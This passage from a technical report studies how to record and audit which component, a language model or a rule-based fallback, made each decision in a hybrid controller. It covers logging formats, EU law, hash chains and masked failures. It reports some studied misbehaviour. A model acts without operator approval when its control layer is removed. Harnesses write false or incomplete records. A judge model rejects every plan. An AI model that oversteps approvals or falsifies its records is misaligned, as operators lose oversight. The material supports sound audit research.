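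Qi and Guan wrote this safety layer in code and left it out of the prompt, so a model's explanation could describe keeping a steady speed while the safety program braked the car. The explanation is evidence of what the model proposed, but an investigator needs the safety program's record to know what the car did. Explanations can also be missing, as they are after a timeout, or false, as when the agents in *Narrow and Deep* described setpoint changes that never took place.

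### When a learned score meets a rule

In some hybrid systems, the model supplies a score and a rule turns it into an action. Solozobov gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72, just under the 0.75 threshold for human review. The system lets the payment through, and it turns out to be fraudulent. The rule applied its threshold correctly, so an investigator has to ask whether the score was too low or the threshold too high for that type of payment.

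Solozobov proposes a trace that covers the handover between the model and the rules. It records the score, the threshold, the circumstances that informed the threshold, and the path through the rules. Separate logs tend to fail to capture this handover because the model and the rules often run in different subsystems, whose logs have different formats and retention periods. Different teams may also be responsible for each, such as data scientists for the model and compliance staff for the rules.

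The proposal is based on analysis and was not tested on a running system. Solozobov also judges how many of six kinds of evidence each type of system produces without extra instrumentation: five for pure rules, three for hybrids, one for conventional machine learning with human reviewers, and none for multi-agent systems built on language models. Another analyst might score them differently. Hybrids are weak on the origin of the model's input data, the quality of its scores, and the timing between components, all of which a designer can choose to log.

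Solozobov's *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) defines a data format for decision records. In this format, a complete record of a hybrid decision must include at least two of the following: the model's output, the rules the program evaluated, and the result from a policy engine (software that applies an organization's policies). It must also state how the system combined them, for instance by weighting them or letting one override another.

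The format needs two adjustments for a language-model controller. Its override section covers only human intervention, so a fire-alarm rule that replaces a valid proposal must be recorded with the other rules. Its "trigger" field stores whatever started the decision, such as a schedule or a request, so a timeout that activated the fallback needs a separate field, which the format allows developers to add.

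### A full implementation

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, kept records close to the specification above. They simulated 300 firms deciding over 300 days whether to buy AI services and insurance against AI failures. The language model Qwen3-8B made the firms' decisions and conducted both sides of the price negotiations. The simulation controls no machinery, but as in a hybrid control system, a program parses and checks the model's answers and has a fixed rule for those it cannot read.

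Each decision record contains the type of decision, the firm's situation, the complete prompt, every raw response, the parsed answer, the action after the program applied its limits, and the reason for any fallback. Negotiation records contain the same information for each side and round. The model version and settings were the same throughout, so Yuan and colleagues could document them separately.

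Six runs produced 262,563 decision points that used the model, made up of 179,926 decisions by firms and 82,637 negotiation rounds. The model's first answer was valid in all but 11. The program then asked the model again, up to twice, and got a valid answer in ten of the 11 cases. In the remaining case, a decision about whether to keep or drop an AI service, a fixed rule supplied the response. Yuan and colleagues call the extra requests repairs, but they are retries, because the model wrote the new answers and is still their source.

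One fallback in 262,563 is a rate of about 0.0004%, compared with 0.0744% for ThermoLLM. The difference is weak evidence about the two models, because the simulation allows three attempts and corrects many out-of-range numbers itself. Yuan and colleagues also switched off the fallback for timeouts and failed connections, so only an unreadable answer could trigger the fallback rule.

Rules also affected valid answers, and the count leaves out this effect. When a firm considers buying an AI service, the model returns yes or no and a readiness score between 0 and 1. The program accepts a yes only if the score is at least 0.026 above a threshold, which a formula sets between 0.55 and 0.935 based on the firm's traits, recent losses and other conditions. With a yes and a score of 0.70, the firm can go ahead at a threshold of 0.60 but not at 0.70.

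In decisions about keeping an existing service, the model returns an action and a score for leaving. If the two conflict, the program follows the score, so a firm with a score of 0.65 leaves even if the model's stated action was to stay. The records contain both the parsed answer and the final action, so an auditor could count how often the score overrode the stated action. They also contain the threshold, because the program includes it in the prompt, so an auditor can reconstruct how the rule turned the score into an action, as in the fraud example.

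### Mapping the record onto W3C PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV in 2013 as a general model for describing where data came from. Engineers can use it to exchange provenance records between tools. PROV represents the data's history as a graph with three types of node. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file or a number. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organization or program with some responsibility for an activity.

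| PROV type | Parts of a decision record |
|---|---|
| Entity | Input state, prompt, raw answer, parsed proposal, validator result, executed action |
| Activity | Calling the model, parsing, validating, repairing, running the fallback, sending the command |
| Agent | The model, validator, fallback and controller, each with its version, and the operator |

The links between nodes record where an action came from. If the program clips 1.4 to 1.0, a "was derived from" link connects the executed action to the model's proposal. If the fallback orders full heat, the derivation link connects the action to the temperature readings instead of the proposal. PROV can also link an activity to the entity that started it, called the trigger, so the graph can show the validator's rejection as the reason the fallback ran.

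PROV defines how to structure a record, but each project still has to decide what to put in it. Solozobov points out that PROV has no specific class for the motives behind an action and that its graph does not include the model's internal reasoning. A PROV record can show which model version produced a proposal, but not why the model chose the value 1.4.

### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, stores data in *spans*, each of which describes one operation from start to finish. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives common names to the data about each model call. These fields cover the model's side of a decision record well, including the provider, the settings, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and the type of any error, such as a timeout.

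The record has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which helps engineers notice when a provider has switched versions. Another field gives the reason the model stopped writing. The value "length" normally means the answer reached its size limit, which would explain JSON that breaks off halfway.

Recording the prompt and the answer is optional, and the conventions include a warning that both are likely to contain sensitive information. In the OpenTelemetry add-on for OpenAI's software, for example, developers have to switch on content capture explicitly, as the database company Greptime (2026) explains. A team that keeps the default settings may therefore have records of successful calls that don't include the model's answers.

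The fields for a model call stop at the response, so they don't record the validator's result, a repair, a fallback or the executed action. A call that returns "heater at 1.4" counts as a success even if the system rejected the answer. If the controller skips the model, there is no model-call span at all. Developers can record these steps and skipped calls by creating a span for the whole decision, placing any model call inside it and adding their own fields, but different companies will probably choose different names for the same things.

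The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development, and had made no official release from there by 21 August. They now also cover agents' steps and evaluation results, and a developer could perhaps store a validator's verdict as an evaluation. Records kept for years should include the version of the conventions they follow.

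### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems. These include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A language model that restores a power grid or runs traffic signals could fall into this group, while an ordinary office thermostat probably would not. Solozobov sets out the main duties:

- Article 12 requires that a system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
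- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the system, to keep the logs for an appropriate period of at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A grace period may apply to some systems already on the market.

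None of the three articles explicitly requires a system to record the source of each decision. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and the decision source is not among them. A regulator could still argue that a switch from the model to the fallback is an event relevant to identifying risk. That argument would support logging each fallback but gives less reason to label every ordinary decision.

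UN Regulation 157 is more specific but covers only automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car within its lane. Each car with such a system must have a recorder that logs when the system becomes active or inactive, when it signals the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry includes the time and, where appropriate, a reason, such as the driver turning the steering wheel.

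Investigators can use these entries to establish whether the driver or the system was in control at a given moment. The regulation requires a record of control over periods of time, but not the source of each steering command. If the lane-keeping software combined a learned model with fixed rules, the recorder would not have to show which of them produced a command to steer left. The entry for an emergency manoeuvre comes closest to showing this, but it identifies the type of action and not the component that produced it.

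### Storage, privacy and delay

Records from slow controllers take up little space. A building controller like ThermoLLM makes 96 decisions a day, so at 20 kilobytes per record, a year of records would take up about 700 megabytes. One of Qi and Guan's simulated cars makes two decisions a second. If it drove around the clock, records of the same size would take up about 3.5 gigabytes a day, or some 630 gigabytes over six months. Storing the fixed part of the prompt once, and only its version number in each record, would make the records considerably smaller. When a model only adjusts the settings of a millisecond controller, as in Wadayama's radio system, the program can record each change of settings once, and the controller's log can refer to that record.

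Solozobov proposes three levels of detail, so that routine decisions can have shorter records. The lightest omits the model and rule sections, so if a controller labels all its decisions "hybrid", these records cannot show which component acted. Random sampling also tends to miss rare events. A 1% sample of ThermoLLM's 4,032 decisions would have only about a 3% chance of including any of its roughly three fallbacks.

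The system should store the source and trigger of every decision, and a full record whenever it does anything other than accept a valid proposal from the language model. It should also keep full records for a random sample of accepted proposals, since a valid proposal can still be a poor decision.

Decision records can compromise privacy, since temperature and occupancy readings can reveal when people are at home and operators may put names in their instructions. Solozobov recommends replacing personal inputs with a hash, a short code computed from the data that lets someone verify the original without keeping it in the record. This works poorly for control data. An auditor cannot tell from a hashed temperature whether a room was more than one degree too cold, and a thermostat reading has so few plausible values that anyone could hash them all and find the match.

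Encryption suits these fields better, because an auditor with the key can still read them. Deleting the key later makes the personal data unreadable without removing the record, which is useful if the log is also protected against alteration. Solozobov lists revoking keys among the ways to meet European data-protection rules on erasure. Before deleting a key, the operator has to estimate how long an investigation might need the data, since nobody can rerun the fallback on unreadable inputs.

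Logging delay matters only for fast controllers. One clinical logging system that Solozobov cites took a median of 3.2 milliseconds to verify each event, which is negligible beside the 4 seconds ThermoLLM waits for its model. A controller that acts every few milliseconds could hold records in memory while another program writes them to disk, but a crash would destroy the latest records, which investigators would most want to see. Designers must also decide what happens when the disk is full. For a heater in winter, it is probably safer to keep running and count the missing records than to stop.

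## Checking that the record is true

A complete record can still be wrong, because the controller writes labels such as "model accepted" about its own decisions, and a programming error can make them false. An audit tests the logged labels against other evidence, preferably evidence that the controller did not write. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing what a system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility, all from trustworthy evidence. According to the paper, the records of language-model agents often omit retries and fallbacks or represent them poorly. An auditor needs those events to establish where a decision came from.

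### Trace2Policy's unused model

*Trace2Policy* provides a good example of an audit that worked with poor records. Its logistics pipeline recommends whether to approve or reject appeals about liability for damaged parcels, and human auditors make the final decision. The pipeline applies about nine layers of rules in a fixed order and stops at the first rule that decides the case. A language model handles any case the rules leave undecided.

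According to the documentation, the model decided under 1% of cases. The developers checked this figure on three sets of past cases, 3,349 in all. The program didn't record whether the model or a rule had made each decision, but it stored a reason for each one, and the rules build their reasons from fixed templates. The developers compared the stored reasons with the templates and found that every one matched, so the model had decided none of these cases.

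The order of the rules explained the result. An earlier version of the pipeline sent a few cases to the model. The developers later added a step before the model by moving up a default rule that approves any case lacking decisive evidence, and after that no case could reach the model. The documentation still described the earlier version.

The difference between "under 1%" and 0% could be as many as 33 of the 3,349 cases. An engineer investigating a bad recommendation might reasonably have suspected the model, even though it had made none of the recommendations. A quick look at the code could also have misled the engineer, because the code still contained the call to the model. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues more generally that a configuration is evidence of what an agent could do, but that establishing what it did requires a record of the run.

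### Switching the model on

The developers then tested whether the model would help. They disabled the default approval, so that undecided cases went to Claude Opus 4.6. Their test program did not log calls to the model, and they had to reconstruct the calls from the stored reasons. Three kinds of reason indicated a call:

- **Model succeeded:** the reason was free text that matched none of the 33 known rule templates, so the model had presumably written it.
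- **Model overridden:** a fixed phrase meant that the model had proposed a rejection and a safety rule had replaced it, because the packaging was on record as intact and there was no hard evidence against the appeal.
- **Model failed:** another fixed phrase meant that the call had ended in an error or an unreadable answer, after which the program approved the case.

The sum of successes, overrides and failures gives the call rate, the share of cases in which the program tried to use the model. The model determined the result only when it succeeded. For example, if the program calls the model in 150 of 1,000 cases, with 100 successes, 30 overrides and 20 failures, the call rate is 15%, but the model decided only 10% of the cases. *Trace2Policy* gives only the sums for its final results, so the model's share of those decisions is unknown.

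The count of successes also relies on elimination, so if a developer had added a rule and forgotten to list its template, the reconstruction would have attributed that rule's decisions to the model.

In the first run, the program called the model in 13.5% of cases, but every call failed with HTTP 502, a gateway error. The network settings sent the requests through a company proxy, and the internal model service did not accept traffic from it. After each failure the program approved the case, as the default rule had done before, so the experiment in effect compared the rules with themselves, and accuracy on the first test set stayed about the same. The breakdown exposed this masked failure by showing that no call had succeeded, whereas the total call rate alone would have looked normal.

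The developers bypassed the proxy and reran the test. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a program that approves every case.

| Test set | Cases | Rules alone | With the model | Change (points) | Call rate | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 993 | 79.6% | 78.6% | −1.0 | 13.3% | 74.6% |
| Held-out set | 1,462 | 77.3% | 74.4% | −2.9 | 15.6% | 76.6% |
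| Most recent week | 894 | 76.8% | 72.5% | −4.3 | 19.7% | 74.6% |

With the model working, the pipeline did worse on all three sets, and on two of them it did worse than approving everything.

*Trace2Policy* attributes the loss to false rejections, meaning appeals that the model rejected and the human auditors approved. The published counts of false rejections rise from 44 to 59 on the training set, from 59 to 140 on the held-out set, and from 86 to 96 on the most recent week, but the starting values of 59 and 86 were probably swapped. Accuracy on the most recent week fell by 4.3 points on 894 cases, which is about 38 extra errors. The experiment could only turn approvals into rejections, so 10 extra false rejections cannot account for that fall. The paper's precision and recall figures also imply that the rules alone made about 89 false rejections on the held-out set and 57 on the most recent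 week. With the two values switched back, the increases are 15, 54 and 37, which roughly fit the losses in accuracy.

The result comes from one task in which about three-quarters of appeals deserve approval, so approving by default is usually right and a model inclined to reject will do badly. The developers had also spent 22 days tuning the rules, partly on cases from the most recent week, and had not calibrated the model in the same way. The human auditors could see the system's recommendation before deciding, which may have pulled their decisions toward it and inflated the measured accuracy. On a separate set of 139 cases, the same model with no rules scored 82.7% and the rule pipeline scored 74.1%, reversing the ranking.

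### Stating a claim that an auditor can test

"Under 1% of cases" could refer to calls, successful answers or final decisions, and each reading would need a different test. Zhao argues that an auditor can check a claim about an agent only if four things are settled in advance: the policy and its version; the actions and period covered; the records needed and who writes them; and the rule for reaching a verdict. For a building controller, a testable claim might be that the model supplied at least 98% of the actions executed in a given week, counting repaired proposals as the model's. The evidence would be the controller's log and the model provider's call records.

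Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. In one example, an email needed a person's approval. The surviving records contain no approval, but the server's log for that hour was lost, so one may have existed. The verdict is therefore undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. Similarly, a missing decision record is not evidence that the fallback acted.

*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, concerns a company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto told investors that the system's "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, but it did not define the term and counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Off-site workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, entered every order in the first version built on Presto's own technology, and about 70% of orders in a later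 pilot version. These were people rather than fixed rules, but crediting a model with its fallback's decisions overstates its performance in the same way. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the Commission imposed no fine.

### An audit procedure

Suppose a building controller like ThermoLLM makes 672 decisions in a week, one every 15 minutes, and calls the model once for each. Its log has 671 records. Of these, 662 are labelled "model accepted", six are fallbacks after invalid answers, and three after failed connections. On these figures, the model supplied 98.7% of the actions, which would satisfy the claim of at least 98%.

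An auditor can start with the model provider's records. The 662 accepted proposals and six invalid answers should match 668 completed calls. If the provider lists only 640, and 28 of the "model accepted" decisions have no matching call, the program may have reused stored answers or called a second provider, or the labels may be false. Token counts help check an answer's contents. The provider may bill for more tokens than the stored answer contains, since some models produce hidden reasoning, but a bill for far fewer suggests that someone has changed the answer.

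If the provider keeps complete copies of the calls, the auditor can compare the text itself. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents in *Hearsay*. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, also writes the record of what the agent did, so they kept a separate ledger, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. In one set of runs, they retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. A similar check in the *Trace2Policy* experiment would have revealed the broken first run immediately, because the model service would have had no record of a successful call.

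Provider records can also expose missing retries. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one action per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but its record omits both the rejected reply and the rejection. Dai and colleagues found rejected replies missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. A controller that left invalid first attempts out of its record in this way would make its model look more reliable than it was, but the provider's record would show more calls than the controller's.

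The auditor then reruns the parser and validator on every stored answer, using the versions named in the record. Both are deterministic, so the results should be the same. If an answer recorded as invalid now passes, the record may name the wrong version, or the validator may have used information that the record lacks, such as the state of the equipment. The auditor should also check that accepted answers are valid, since a faulty validator could have let an invalid one through.

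The auditor can also replay the fallback on the stored inputs and compare its output with the executed action. A mismatch in any of the nine fallback records would mean the label, the rule version or the inputs are wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because the model and the rule often choose the same action. Replaying the fallback is still useful for the 28 decisions without a matching call. If its output equals the executed action in all 28, and the rule's choices usually differ from the model's, the controller has probably labeled fallback decisions as the model's.

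Finally, the auditor should look for decisions without records. A week has 672 intervals and the log has 671 records, so one is missing. A gap in the decision numbers would show which one, and the equipment's command log could show whether the controller acted at that time. The auditor has to check each log against the other, because either may contain an action that the other lacks.

Even a second log may not show where an action came from. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's log lists three emails, while the mail gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, or its log may have lost the entry. A person may also have used the account, so the gateway's log alone does not establish who sent the email.

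If the auditor cannot resolve the 28 unmatched decisions or the missing one, the model's share lies somewhere between two limits:

- Lowest: 634 of 672, or 94.3%, if the model supplied none of them.
- Highest: 663 of 672, or 98.7%, if it supplied all of them.

The claim of at least 98% is therefore undecidable, although the log on its own seemed to support it.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for these comparisons. Dai and colleagues made one subtle change to each of 115 records and asked people and language models to spot the altered copies. The human readers, by majority vote among three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. One model flagged 49% and 5%, respectively. In a later test, a program compared each record with the outside ledger, using rules fixed before the runs began. It found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

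The provider's copy is also limited, because it contains only what the controller sent. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed the output of failing software tests to "passed" before either the model or the record received it, so the copy of the model's traffic contained the same false result. A separate record of how each test process had ended revealed the false results in all 11 runs that included a failing test. In a building, if the controller sends the model a false temperature, the provider's copy will contain that false temperature too. The counterpart to the separate record would be the sensor's own log.

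### Hash-chained logs

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log since the controller wrote it. A hash chain can help because each record contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an early record breaks its link to the next. The records below use invented four-character hashes, which are much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
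|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 07:42, heater 1.0, fallback | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 07:43, heater 0.8, model accepted | 7c1e | b25a |
| 3 | 07:44, heater 0.6, model accepted | b25a | 19f4 |

Suppose someone changes the source in record 1 from "fallback" to "model accepted". The record's hash changes, perhaps to e803, but record 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e. If the person updates record 2 to match, the hash of record 2 no longer matches the value in record 3. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later record.

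Someone who controls the whole log can easily rewrite it from any point and recalculate the chain, or delete the latest records. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI that designs genomes, acknowledges that an administrator could do this to its own audit log. Deleting record 3 of a three-record log leaves records 1 and 2 as a valid chain, so an auditor cannot tell that a third record existed.

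The last record is the weakest point because no later record contains its hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026, *Agent Flight Recorder*) edited a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. Checking the hash chain revealed every edit except the one in the final entry. It also could not detect a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows them to different people.

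The remedy for all of these is to give the latest hash and the number of records to someone outside the operator's control. An auditor who holds "three records, 19f4" can detect any later change to those three records because it would produce a different final hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a hash for each batch of records on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 records in batches of 100. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds. They consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit, so few building operators would need a blockchain.

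A hash chain can pass verification even when the original entry is false. If the controller writes "model accepted" for an action that the fallback chose, the chain preserves the false label and every hash matches. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding harness and making the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but comparing the records with the outside ledger exposed the falsehood every time.

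A hash chain cannot detect events that were never logged, just as it cannot detect false labels. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not guarantee that every event reaches the log. They also warn, following a 1999 paper by Schneier and Kelsey, that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker takes over the machine. A second log, written by a different program, can reveal at least some of these problems, but such logs seem to be rare. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

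### Automated audits in a control-room study

Auditors can automate many of these comparisons. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, applied automated checks to every run of an assistant for power-grid operators. The assistant worked with a digital twin, a computer model of the Greek transmission network based on operational measurements. The language model chose which analysis tools to use and with what settings, and a separate control layer checked each request before anything ran. The layer enforced four rules:

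- The assistant may use only approved tools.
- It may take no more than a set number of steps, five by default.
- It needs an operator's approval for any action with side effects.
- Every number it reports must come from the tools' results or from the checked settings of a request.

The test program determined compliance from the stored audit records rather than the model's account of what it had done. It first compared the tool calls listed in the assistant's response with the stored records. If records were missing or inconsistent, the run failed the task and could not count as compliant with any rule. This is stricter than Zhao's approach, in which missing evidence makes a claim undecidable, and it prevents a system from improving its score by losing records.

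The main test had 118 tasks, each run five times, for 590 runs. The responses matched the stored records in all 590, and the automated scores agreed with a manual check of a sample of 50. The assistant completed 93.7% of the runs successfully and never broke a rule. The rules also held in a second test of 1,416 runs with four different models.

A perfect result still leaves some uncertainty. If the true compliance rate is *p*, the chance of 590 compliant runs in a row is *p*⁵⁹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

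*p* = 0.05^(1/590) ≈ 99.49%

so a violation rate of about one in 200 would still be compatible with the result. The calculation treats the runs as independent, although each task appears five times and many tasks share the same wording. Mylonas and colleagues accordingly apply the bound to their test set and not to live operation.

They also ran the system without each of its two main parts, running every task three times. Without the control layer, the model carried out side-effect actions without approval in all 45 runs that required approval. With a simple rule-based program in place of the model, the system still followed all four rules, but its success rate fell from 94.1% to 82.2%. Of that program's 42 failures on the ordinary analysis tasks, 36 were on tasks with several steps, which it could not complete because it was built to choose a single action. A more capable set of rules might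 have narrowed the gap.

The audit trail was also useful when the model made mistakes. In 11 of the 590 runs, the model chose the wrong data or settings, for example by retrieving a forecast of electricity generation when the operator had asked for demand. The numbers did come from the tools, so these runs complied with all four rules. But each answer listed the tool and settings used, so an operator could notice the error.

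The study's main weakness as an audit is that the same software enforced the rules, produced the responses and stored the records. Comparing the responses with the records can reveal an action missing from one of them, but not an action missing from both. An auditor of a live control room would also want logs written separately by the analysis tools, or by the grid equipment if the assistant could operate it.

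## How fallback hides model failure

Operators rarely read decision records while a system seems to be working. They watch its results, such as room temperatures or traffic queues, and a competent fallback can keep those results close to normal after the model has stopped working. A model failure hidden in this way is a *masked failure*. In the first test of the model in Trace2Policy, for example, every call ended in an HTTP 502 error, but accuracy stayed about the same.

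The formula for the system's success rate, *S* = (1 − *f*)*m* + *fr*, gives the size of the effect. Here *f* is the fallback rate, *m* is the success rate of the model's actions and *r* is that of the fallback's actions. If the fallback rate rises from *f*₁ to *f*₂ while *m* and *r* stay the same, the system's success rate changes by

(*f*₂ − *f*₁) × (*r* − *m*)

When the fallback is nearly as good as the model, *r* − *m* is close to zero, and even a large rise in the fallback rate has little effect on the system's success rate. Suppose the model succeeds in 92% of its decisions and the fallback in 90%, and a connection fault raises the fallback rate from 2% to 60%. The system's success rate falls from 92.0% to 90.8%, a drop of 1.2 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a difference of about that size between 1,000 decisions from before the fault and 1,000 from after it. The number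 of fallbacks in those samples would rise from about 20 to about 600.

If the rules do the task better than the model, results improve when the model fails. Whether the operator notices a failure also depends on what they measure. A fallback that heats generously will keep the rooms warm during a model outage, so the failure won't show in the temperatures, but it may show in the energy bill.

### Fault masking and latent faults

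Engineers who build redundant systems have long dealt with this problem. In *fault masking*, spare components keep a fault from affecting the output. For example, when one of three identical computers in a majority vote fails, the other two outvote it. The output stays correct, but a second failure could now leave the system without a correct majority. Engineers call a fault *latent* while it is present but undetected.

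A controller with a language model and a fallback loses its margin in the same way. Once the model has failed, the fallback is the only working controller, and the danger grows with the time it spends alone. If the fallback fails at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it fails within *T* hours is

1 − *e*^(−*λT*)

which is close to *λT* when *λT* is small. Suppose the fallback fails once every 10,000 hours on average. If engineers notice that the model is down and repair it within an hour, the chance of losing both is about 0.01%. If nobody notices for 30 days, the chance is about 7%.

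The language model's failure is easier to miss than a fault in the voting computers, for two reasons. Voting computers all calculate the same thing, so any disagreement reveals a fault. A fallback normally acts only after a trigger, when there may be no usable proposal from the model to compare with the fallback's decision. The fallback is also usually less capable than the model. A thermostat rule can hold an ordinary temperature, but it can't follow an instruction to warm the hall before Thursday's concert. The designers installed the model to follow such instructions, but its loss may go unnoticed until somebody gives one.

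A well-designed voting system reports each disagreement so that technicians can replace the faulty computer. The equivalent in a hybrid controller is an alarm on the fallback rate, separate from any alarm on the results. If fallbacks are independent, then with 96 decisions a day and ThermoLLM's fallback rate of 0.0744%, three or more in one day should happen less than once in 40 years. An alarm triggered by three fallbacks in a day would therefore cause few false alarms and detect a complete outage within 45 minutes.

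### The marine-robot audit

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *One Ocean, Many Tasks*, counted fallbacks in a system where the fallbacks appear to have hidden a good deal of model failure. They built a simulator for teams of underwater and surface vehicles, with currents taken from ocean data. Every 200 simulation steps, the language model assigns vehicles to targets or chooses their next waypoints, and a conventional controller moves them. If the model's answer fails or is invalid, the system uses a deterministic rule for that task instead.

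The audit covered 72 episodes, with eight methods each run on three tasks from three random starting conditions. Six methods used language models and accounted for 54 of the episodes. The other two were a hand-written heuristic and a small neural network trained to imitate it. In pollution cleanup, the vehicles had to visit 12 sources and spend eight seconds at each. In the area scan, they had to cover at least 82% of a region, and in pipeline inspection, they had to pass within five metres of all six leaks. The table combines the results for the six language models.

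| Task | Valid plans | Fallback rate | Successful episodes | Average completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution cleanup | 43.0% | 57.0% | 15 of 18 | 0.972 |
| Area scan | 83.1% | 16.9% | 5 of 18 | 0.758 |
| Pipeline inspection | 89.1% | 10.9% | 8 of 18 | 0.611 |

The language models failed to produce a usable plan most often in cleanup, yet the vehicles dealt with 97% of the sources, the highest completion rate of the three tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that when the models gave invalid or duplicate assignments, a competent allocation rule made the decision instead. In the other two tasks, most plans were valid but many were poor. Some sent vehicles back over areas they had already scanned, and a valid inspection plan could still miss the leaks.

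This comparison doesn't prove that the fallback rescued the cleanup runs, because the tasks also differ in difficulty, and cleanup might be so easy that even mediocre plans succeed. In a larger experiment with doubled currents, the heuristic alone completed 87% of the cleanup, and the six language models completed between 81% and 87%. These close scores are some further evidence that a similar rule was making many of the models' decisions, although the heuristic and the fallback may not be identical programs.

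The results for each model are just as hard to interpret from success alone. All six models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

| Model | Planner calls | Valid plans | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 49 | 36.7% | 5 of 9 |
| Llama2-7B | 60 | 95.0% | 3 of 9 |
| Llama3-8B | 61 | 86.9% | 4 of 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 | 80.0% | 5 of 9 |
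| Qwen2-7B | 43 | 81.4% | 5 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59 | 86.4% | 6 of 9 |

ChatGLM3-6B had by far the fewest valid plans (18 in 49 calls) and a success rate of 0.556, while Llama2-7B had the most valid plans (57 in 60 calls) and the lowest success rate, 0.333. Nine episodes per model are too few to rank the two on success. The 95% confidence interval for five successes in nine episodes is about 21% to 86%, and two equally good models would still differ by at least two successes about 48% of the time. The difference in validity is much more certain, even allowing for the similarity between calls within an episode.

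The larger experiment does support the ranking. Over 120 episodes each, ChatGLM3-6B succeeded in 55.0% and Llama2-7B in 30.8%. ChatGLM3-6B matched the heuristic's success rate in cleanup (60.0%) and scanning (77.5%). Liu and colleagues cite its results on these two tasks as a sign that the model is competitive, but the results could equally mean that a rule replaced most of its plans. Pipeline inspection fits that explanation less well, because ChatGLM3-6B succeeded in only 27.5% of episodes there and the heuristic in 60.0%. A count of fallbacks for each model on each task would help show which explanation is right, but the audit's tables give fallback rates by model and by task separately.

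### A planner whose plans never ran

A backup can also hide a failure when it is a simpler way of using the same model. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, tested agents on questions that require four linked facts, such as who was the son of an explorer of the continent where a certain person was born. The agents searched a set of 20 paragraphs for each question and controlled no machinery. Every role used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

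In the fullest version of the system, the model wrote a plan that split the question into subtasks. Fixed checks screened the plan, and then a separate call to the same model approved or rejected it. After repeated rejections, the system stopped planning and handled the question as a single task.

The judge rejected every plan in all five runs. It repeatedly objected that the plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so rewriting the plan could not resolve this objection. The system therefore behaved like a simpler version with no planner and got the same score, four correct answers out of five. It also made about 15 model calls per question, compared with 12 for the simpler version. An engineer who saw only the score might have concluded that planning worked well, even though no plan had run.

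Afoud and Wu found the real pattern when they sorted the runs by whether the system had executed a plan. Of the 12 runs with an executed plan, one was correct (8%), compared with 12 of the 15 runs without one (80%). If they had instead sorted the runs by whether the system included a planner, the planning group's success rate would have been 29% (5 of 17), because it would have included four successes that did not result from planning.

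The gap between 0.08 and 0.80 is still weaker evidence than it looks. All the runs with executed plans came from versions with the judge absent or switched off, and the version with the judge switched on never executed a plan. No version executed some plans but not others, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of planning from other differences between the versions.

The runs also cover only five questions, and Afoud and Wu report that repeated passes of the two main versions were exact copies. The 15 runs without a plan therefore contain about five distinct results. The comparison is closer to four correct out of five against one out of five, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because two identical passes should give an even number of correct answers, but the planning version has one correct answer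 in ten runs.

The step limit is another possible cause. Twelve steps divided among four subtasks leave three for each, which is enough to search, read and answer but not to retry a failed search. Planning might have done better with a higher limit.

Both groups faced the same questions, which mostly removes one common source of confounding. In a live system, a judge would probably reject more plans for hard cases. The runs without a plan would then contain more of those cases, so comparing the two groups would make planning look better than it was.

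### A default that lowers the score

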